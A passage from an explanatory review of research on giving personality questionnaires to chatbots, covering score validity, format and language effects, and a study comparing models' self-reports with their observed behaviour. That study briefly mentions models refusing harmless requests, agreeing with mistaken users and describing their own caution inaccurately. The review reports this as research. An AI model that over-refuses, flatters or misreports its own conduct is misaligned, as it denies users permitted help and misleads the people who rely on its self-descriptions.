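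| Copying | Little change | Little change | Later answers rise | Repeats the previous rating |
| Factual denial | Little change | Little change | Later answers stay low | Disagrees |

Offering "does not apply to me" as an answer in some sessions would also help to identify factual denials. Scores near zero can't fall any further, so the neutral sessions could show an effect only when a high score is useful. Adding a scale on which high scores are desirable, such as an empathy questionnaire, would leave room for scores to rise or fall.

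Even a clear reversal would show only that the expected consequences affect the answers. To find out whether the model represents a reader's reaction, researchers would have to look for that representation in its internal activity, suppress it and see whether the scores change. Outside researchers can do this with open models, but only the companies that make ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini have the access needed to test those models this way.

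## Whether the scores measure personality

ChatGPT's zeros may be a poor measure of personality even if they are its usual description of itself, with no attempt to impress anyone. *Personality testing of large language models* (2024) borrows a definition from psychology in which personality is a "relatively stable, consistent, and enduring internal characteristic" that we infer from patterns in how someone acts, thinks and feels. A questionnaire is a quick substitute for observing those patterns over months or years, so its score measures personality only if it agrees with what observation would show.

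For a language model, a valid score would have to meet four requirements:

- It stays about the same when the researcher changes the format, wording or language but asks the same thing.
- The items form the groups that the theory predicts, so that answers about extraversion rise and fall together.
- Different methods of measuring the same trait agree (convergent validity), and they agree more than measures of different traits do (discriminant validity).
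- The score predicts what the model does outside the questionnaire.

Questionnaires given to people don't meet these requirements perfectly either, so validity is a matter of degree. It also depends on the respondents, because a questionnaire can work well for the characters one model plays but badly for comparing different models.

### One model as 1,250 respondents

*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) makes the most thorough case that the scores can be valid. When a journal published the work in December 2025, Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025) called the method the first scientifically validated personality test for chatbots.

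The researchers tested 18 models from the PaLM, Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral and GPT families. They used two Big Five inventories, with 300 and 44 items, and 11 tests of related attributes such as aggression, mood and creativity. They used isolated-item administration, with one item per prompt. Each prompt also contained a short biography, with details such as a liking for remodelling homes. They combined 50 biographies with five versions of the instructions and five of the answer scale, which gave 1,250 simulated respondents per model. They recorded the answer option that the model rated most probable, rather than having the model write an answer.

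The table shows how well the two inventories agreed. The third column is the average correlation between their scores for the same trait. The last column shows how far that average exceeds the average correlation between different traits, ignoring its sign. The researchers required this gap to be at least 0.40.

| Model | Post-training | Correlation for the same trait | Gap to different traits |
|---|---|---|---|
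| PaLM 62B | no | 0.05 | −0.24 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | yes | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | yes | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| Llama 2 70B | no | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | yes | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | yes | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | yes | 0.90 | 0.48 |

Models without post-training failed completely, and among the others, larger models usually did better. Reliability followed the same pattern. Cronbach's alpha was in the mid to high 0.90s for Flan-PaLM 62B, but between −0.55 and 0.67 for the version without post-training. In the larger models with post-training, scores correlated with the other tests much as they do in people. For example, characters with higher agreeableness scores had lower aggression scores.

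The traits were less distinct than the high correlations suggest. GPT-4o's scores for different traits had an average correlation of 0.42 (0.90 minus the gap of 0.48), and GPT-3.5 Turbo's had an average of 0.56. Serapio-García and colleagues describe the Big Five traits in people as only weakly correlated. The models may have made some characters more likeable overall than others, which would affect several traits at once.

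In a second experiment, the researchers described characters with trait adjectives at nine levels of intensity, such as "extremely" or "a bit" anxious. Flan-PaLM 540B's typical score moved by an average of 3.67 points out of a possible 4 between the lowest and highest levels. The largest model in each of four families then wrote social media posts as the same characters, and separate software estimated personality from the posts. The questionnaire scores had an average correlation of 0.67 with these estimates, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people.

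### What the isolated format adds and leaves out

Neither copying nor response bias can explain the high alphas, because the items were presented in isolation and the inventory was keyed in both directions. The capable models must have been responding to the content of the items and the character description.

This can be true even though Meyer and colleagues found that response bias accounts for most of the variation between models on such inventories. They compared different models without assigning them characters. A model can answer very differently when playing a shy person than when playing an outgoing one, even if it differs from other models mainly in which numbers it tends to give.

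The results also cover only one format. Serapio-García and colleagues gave models one item at a time to avoid order effects and the errors that models make with long prompts, and they did not test whether scores from a whole questionnaire given at once would be equally valid. High correlations wouldn't show which format gives the right level, because adding the same amount to every score leaves a correlation unchanged. GPT-4's neuroticism scores with one item per prompt and with 20 differ by more than one standard deviation of human scores, yet its scores in both formats could pass all these tests.

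The correlation of 0.67 with the posts needs similar care. The prompt that told the model to be extremely anxious preceded both the questionnaire and the posts. If the prompt were the only thing connecting them, the expected correlation would be

r(score, posts) = r(prompted level, score) × r(prompted level, posts)

The product of correlations of 0.90 and 0.75, both within the ranges the researchers report, is 0.68. The match is only approximate, since those correlations come from different subsets of the characters, but the prompt alone could plausibly explain the result. The experiment shows that a capable model can play the same character in two tasks. This is useful to developers who design characters, but it is not evidence that a chatbot's score predicts its behaviour when nobody has assigned it a character.

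### Stability across time and languages

Scores can be fairly repeatable when the procedure stays the same. Scimex's *Do chatbots have distinct, reliable personalities?*, a summary of the 2024 study that the definition of personality came from, reports that Llama 3 and GPT-4o answered more consistently over time than GPT-4 and Gemini.

Changing the language of a questionnaire can have a large effect on the scores. In a study published in *Royal Society Open Science* in 2026, researchers in China gave five chatbots a 60-item Big Five inventory in English and Chinese, 30 times in each language. According to PCWPlus' *Más nyelven más személyiségük van az AI chatbotoknak*, a Hungarian report on the study, ChatGPT-4o averaged 4.74 for openness in English and 4.03 in Chinese. DeepSeek-V3 averaged 4.38 in English and 4.81 in Chinese, so ChatGPT-4o scored higher than DeepSeek-V3 in English but lower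 in Chinese.

A simple formula shows why this is worse than a general shift. Let y be the score of model m in format or language f:

y_mf = θ_m + c_f + d_mf + ε

Here θ_m is the model's own level of the trait, c_f is what the format or language adds to every model's score, d_mf is what it adds for that model alone, and ε is chance variation. A researcher who knows c_f can subtract it, and it never changes the ranking of models. A large d_mf can reverse the ranking, and correcting for it requires testing each model in each condition. From English to Chinese, ChatGPT-4o's score fell by 0.71 and DeepSeek-V3's rose by 0.43. The average change is −0.14, and each model is 0.57 away from it, so nearly all of the change is specific to the model.

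A questionnaire's format can have the same kind of effect. When O'Malley gave the GAD-7 one item at a time, GPT-4o mini had the highest anxiety score of four models and o1 the third highest. When the models received the whole form at once, these two swapped places. Interview style changed anxiety scores even more.

Bilingual people also answer personality questionnaires somewhat differently in their two languages, which psychologists call cultural frame switching. *ChatGPT changes its personality and adopts cultural stereotypes*, from the Universitat Oberta de Catalunya, compares ChatGPT's changes to this effect. A model could therefore have a personality and still answer somewhat differently across languages, and imperfect translations may explain part of the difference. But the researchers also found that ChatGPT's answers changed within English, depending on which country's speakers it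 was conversing with, and that they followed national stereotypes. This looks more like the model imitating different people than one respondent adapting to a language.

### One dimension behind 45 questionnaires

Models' answers to a Big Five inventory have generally not formed the five groups that people's answers form. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) cites Dorner and colleagues (2023) for this finding. Sühr and colleagues (2024), a team that shares members with Dorner's, reached a similar conclusion.

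Plisiecki and colleagues looked for whatever structure does exist in the isolated answers of 50 models to 45 questionnaires. The questionnaires covered personality, emotion regulation, thinking styles, values, relationships and wellbeing. The researchers first reduced each questionnaire to one score per model, giving more weight to items that varied together in the models' answers. They standardised these scores so that each questionnaire had a variance of 1. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most between models:

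Π_m = w_1 z_m1 + w_2 z_m2 + … + w_45 z_m45

Here z_mq is model m's score on questionnaire q, and the squares of the weights add up to 1. The first component accounted for 47.1% of the total variance, as much as 21 of the 45 questionnaires would contribute separately, while the second accounted for only 12.0%. Scores on 32 of the 45 questionnaires correlated with the first component at above 0.5 in absolute value. So if two models differ in their scores for empathy, mindfulness and need for certainty, the three questionnaires may largely be measuring the same difference.

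Plisiecki and colleagues call this component the "Pinocchio dimension". They think it partly reflects how readily a model endorses statements about subjective experience, such as feelings and bodily sensations. To test this, they asked the models to answer as a typical human and looked for items on which the models now disagreed less. These included items about mental imagery, inner speech and empathy. A score that gave such items more weight correlated with the component at 0.86. The researchers calculated both from the same neutral answers, so some correlation was inevitable and the figure is less impressive than it sounds.

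Independent ratings of the items give better evidence. Three psychology students who didn't know the hypothesis rated 300 items for properties such as inner-life content and social desirability. Models at one end of the component tended to endorse items about inner life, while models at the other end tended to endorse socially desirable ones. With the other ratings held constant, desirability was a stronger predictor than inner life (standardised coefficients of −0.41 and 0.23).

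The interpretation is incomplete, because the six rated properties together explained 22% of the differences in how strongly items were related to the component. Response bias could account for part of the rest. Some of the most strongly related items also don't fit the interpretation well. Feeling emotionally overwhelmed is at the end associated with inner life, as expected, but loneliness is at the opposite end. The method also kept only one score per questionnaire, so it could not have found five separate traits within a Big Five inventory even if they existed.

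Models from the same developer can score very differently on this component. Scores ranged from −10.34 to 8.05. GPT-5.4 scored 1.42, while GPT-5.4-Pro had the lowest score. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 5.52 and Gemini 2.5 Pro −7.54. Plisiecki and colleagues suggest that post-training creates this dimension by teaching models to be agreeable and not to present themselves as human. But they doubt that developers choose these positions deliberately, because scores vary so much within companies.

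### Self-descriptions as text

Besides having a model pick numbers on a questionnaire, researchers can ask it to describe itself freely and have others judge the text. Mainz University's *Chatbots with personality?* reports a study of this kind from November 2026. Sophie Körner, Sarah Osterholz and Boris Egloff questioned seven models ten times each and 70 people once each, all in German. Respondents filled in questionnaires on the Big Five and self-esteem, then answered open questions about their interests, hopes and behaviour under stress.

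The models' questionnaire profiles were fairly stable across the repetitions. The models scored higher than the people on conscientiousness, agreeableness and emotional stability in these self-report questionnaires. Ten human raters who judged personality from the 140 texts alone also tended to score the models higher than the people on every trait, especially emotional stability. The difference between models and people was therefore similar under both methods.

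That is weaker than showing that the two methods agree about individual models. All seven models could seem calmer than people by both methods, even if the model with the calmest questionnaire score wrote the most anxious text. The university's account does not give the correlation across models that would settle this. The raters could also tell human and AI texts apart with 83% accuracy, so their expectations about machines may have affected their ratings. Finally, both tasks rely on self-description, so a model trained to present itself as calm would do so in both, however it behaved elsewhere.

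### Self-report against behaviour

Contreras tested whether models' questionnaire answers match their behavior. Earlier studies had found mismatches, but they used inventories designed for humans, which may cover the wrong things. Contreras wrote 300 items about things that language models do, such as refusing harmless requests, adding disclaimers and agreeing with mistaken users. Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered each item 30 times, in a new conversation each time. Together with a 44-item Big Five inventory, this produced 258,097 responses.

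The answers formed five groups, which reappeared when Contreras split the data in half. The groups were responsiveness (adapting to the user and engaging with the task), deference (staying within the request and withholding judgement), guardedness (caution and refusal), boldness (originality and confident opinions) and verbosity (preambles, disclaimers and unrequested offers of help). Cronbach's alpha was at least 0.93 for each.

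To measure behaviour, Contreras gave each of the 25 models 20 ordinary user requests, five times each, which produced 2,500 replies. A panel of three AI models rated all the replies on the same five attributes, and 151 people rated a sample of 300 of them. The table shows correlations across the 25 models and how reliable the average human ratings were.

| Attribute | Self-report and human ratings | AI judges and human ratings | Reliability of human ratings |
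|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.51 | |

The observers' ratings are not fully reliable, so even a perfect self-report could correlate with them only up to about the square root of their reliability, which is √0.62 ≈ 0.79 for guardedness and √0.31 ≈ 0.56 for verbosity. The correlation for verbosity, 0.40, is fairly close to its limit. Guardedness is the clearest failure, because observers agreed best about which models were cautious, yet the models' own answers didn't match those ratings at all. Claude Opus 4.6's answers, for example, made it about two standard deviations less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

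With only 25 models, each correlation is imprecise, and the true correlation for verbosity could be zero. The average correlation is more informative, and its 95% confidence interval of −0.07 to 0.18 excludes a moderate overall relation for these requests. Word counts support the human ratings, since self-reported verbosity had a correlation of only 0.12 with reply length.

The question format also affected the results. Some of the 300 items described a situation and offered four possible responses, while the rest were ordinary statements to agree or disagree with. Both formats are self-report, but when they were meant to measure the same tendency, they ranked the models in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of −0.07. This happened even though the instrument was written for language models and had excellent reliability.

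Contreras also found that self-reported responsiveness correlated more strongly with AI judges' ratings (0.53) than with people's (0.18). The difference is barely significant (p = 0.04, with no correction for multiple tests). If it is real, a questionnaire checked against AI judges could seem valid just because models describe and judge helpfulness in the same way.

### Why one study finds 0.67 and another 0.09

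Serapio-García and colleagues compared characters that ranged from one extreme of a trait to the other. Contreras compared models with their ordinary settings, which are probably much more alike. A narrower range lowers a correlation even if the underlying relation is the same. If r is the correlation in the wide group and u is the standard deviation of scores in the narrow group divided by that in the wide group, the expected correlation in the narrow group is

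r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

A correlation of 0.67 would fall to 0.22 in a group with a quarter of the spread, and to 0.09 in a group with a tenth of the spread. This is only a rough guide because the two studies measured different attributes, but it suggests that a narrower range could explain much of the difference, but not all of it. The models in Contreras's study also differed enough for people and AI judges to agree about most of the attributes.

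How well the scores predict behaviour probably also depends on the kind of behaviour. Writing a cheerful post is close to ticking "I am cheerful", because both express a character. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) compared self-reports with behavioural tasks at different stages of training. They found that post-training makes self-reports more stable and more like human ones, but they still don't reliably predict behaviour. Assigning a persona moved questionnaire scores in the intended direction but had little or inconsistent effect on the tasks. A character can therefore carry over from a questionnaire to a piece of writing without affecting how the model makes decisions.

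### Four positions on what the scores mean

Science News' *Are AI chatbot 'personalities' in the eye of the beholder?* describes researchers as divided over whether the scores measure personality. They differ most in how they deal with scores that change with the format.

The most ambitious position is that the scores measure traits. *AI Psychometrics* (Pellert, Lechner and colleagues, 2024) assumes that models acquire something like psychological traits from the many people who wrote their training text, and that these traits can influence their output. The paper uses the word "traits" metaphorically. A defender can add that human traits also allow for variation, since an extravert who is quiet at a funeral is still an extravert. This is a fair reply when an effect shifts every model's score equally, but it is less convincing when two models swap ranks, because a trait is supposed to explain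 the differences between models. Zierahn and colleagues also found that those differences are very small on the Big Five. The trait interpretation is more plausible for characters described in a prompt, but then the trait belongs to the character, and the same model can play a character with the opposite trait.

Others think the scores describe a default persona, the assistant character that models learn in post-training. This would explain why the models in the Mainz and *Royal Society Open Science* studies tended to present themselves as agreeable, reliable and calm, and why their self-descriptions need not match their behaviour. Contreras favours an explanation of this kind. The results for models without post-training also seem to support it, though those models may have failed just because they were bad at following questionnaire instructions.

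On this view, scores change when a format or role moves the model away from its default. That fits the therapy interviews well, but it fits the effect of the number of items per prompt less well. GPT-4 was playing no other role when it received a single statement, yet its answers were much less flattering than when it received 20. Perhaps one statement does little to evoke the assistant persona, but someone would have to measure that independently, because otherwise the persona could be used to explain any score after the fact.

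A more cautious group treats the scores as behavioural fingerprints, meaning regularities in what one model does under one protocol. *A critical analysis of MBTI-based personality profiling with large language models* takes roughly this view and describes the scores as behavioural tendencies that depend on context, training data and alignment. On this view, scores can differ between formats without contradiction, because the format is part of what each score describes. But a score then supports no conclusion about any other format, and the name of the trait adds nothing, since a model's answers to 44 geometry questions could identify it just as well if they were equally repeatable.

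Finally, some researchers think human instruments do not apply to models at all. Dorner, Sühr and their colleagues base this on the missing structure. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Aren't Human*, compare models' test responses with six defining features of personality and find that they fully meet none. The statistical version of the argument concerns measurement invariance. To compare a person's score with a model's, the same trait level θ should lead to the same probability of each answer x in both groups:

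P(x | θ, person) = P(x | θ, model)

If a questionnaire doesn't measure the same trait in models as in people, a neuroticism score of 2 may mean something different in a model, or nothing at all. The evidence on response bias and structure makes it very unlikely that most current inventories measure the same trait in both. Dependence on format adds to the doubt but isn't proof, because human answers can also depend on how a question is asked.

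Two results count against the strongest form of this position. First, human inventories distinguish the characters that a capable model plays, so they measure something in that setting. Second, Contreras's items were about what language models do, but the answers did not predict behaviour. Replacing human questions with more suitable ones may therefore not be enough, because the problem could be self-report itself.

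### Uses of a score

| Position | Comparing versions under a fixed protocol | Predicting conduct | Describing character to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trait | yes | yes, if the score holds across formats | yes |
| Default persona | yes | only how the model presents itself | as a description of its self-presentation |
| Fingerprint | yes | only after a separate test of that conduct | no |
| Human instruments do not apply | as a change in answers, without trait names | no | no |

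All four positions allow comparisons between versions, and *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* provides an example. The researchers gave the same inventory 20 times to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5. Average conscientiousness was 4.06, 4.12 and 4.69. The standard deviations for the last two models were 0.32 and 0.16, so the standard error of their difference is

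√(0.32²/20 + 0.16²/20) = 0.08

The increase of 0.57 is about seven times that, so GPT-5 does answer differently under this protocol. Neuroticism rose from 1.98 to 2.11, which is only 1.3 standard errors and could easily be chance. A developer could use such a comparison to notice that an update had changed how a model describes itself. The protocol did differ slightly between models, because the older ones ran at a temperature of 0.7 and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning effort. The researchers report that these settings hardly changed the averages.

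The comparison shows that the answers changed, but not that GPT-5 works more carefully, which would have to be judged from its work. Psychologists rely on questionnaires partly because they can't follow people around for months, but Contreras could collect 2,500 replies from 25 models and have people rate some of them. Contreras recommends basing claims about a model's caution or helpfulness on such rated samples. PsyPost's *How steering an AI's personality changes the way it interacts with others* adds that results for one version may not apply to the next, since a model's behaviour depends largely on how its producer shapes it. The samples would therefore need to be collected and rated again after each update.

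Describing a chatbot's character to the public is the riskiest use of these scores, because most readers will take "emotionally stable" or "moderately anxious" as a prediction of how the chatbot will behave in their own conversations. Only the trait position supports that reading, and it is the least able to explain why scores change with the format. The evidence supports a narrower description, such as "when asked one question at a time in English, with no assigned role, this version usually describes itself as calm".
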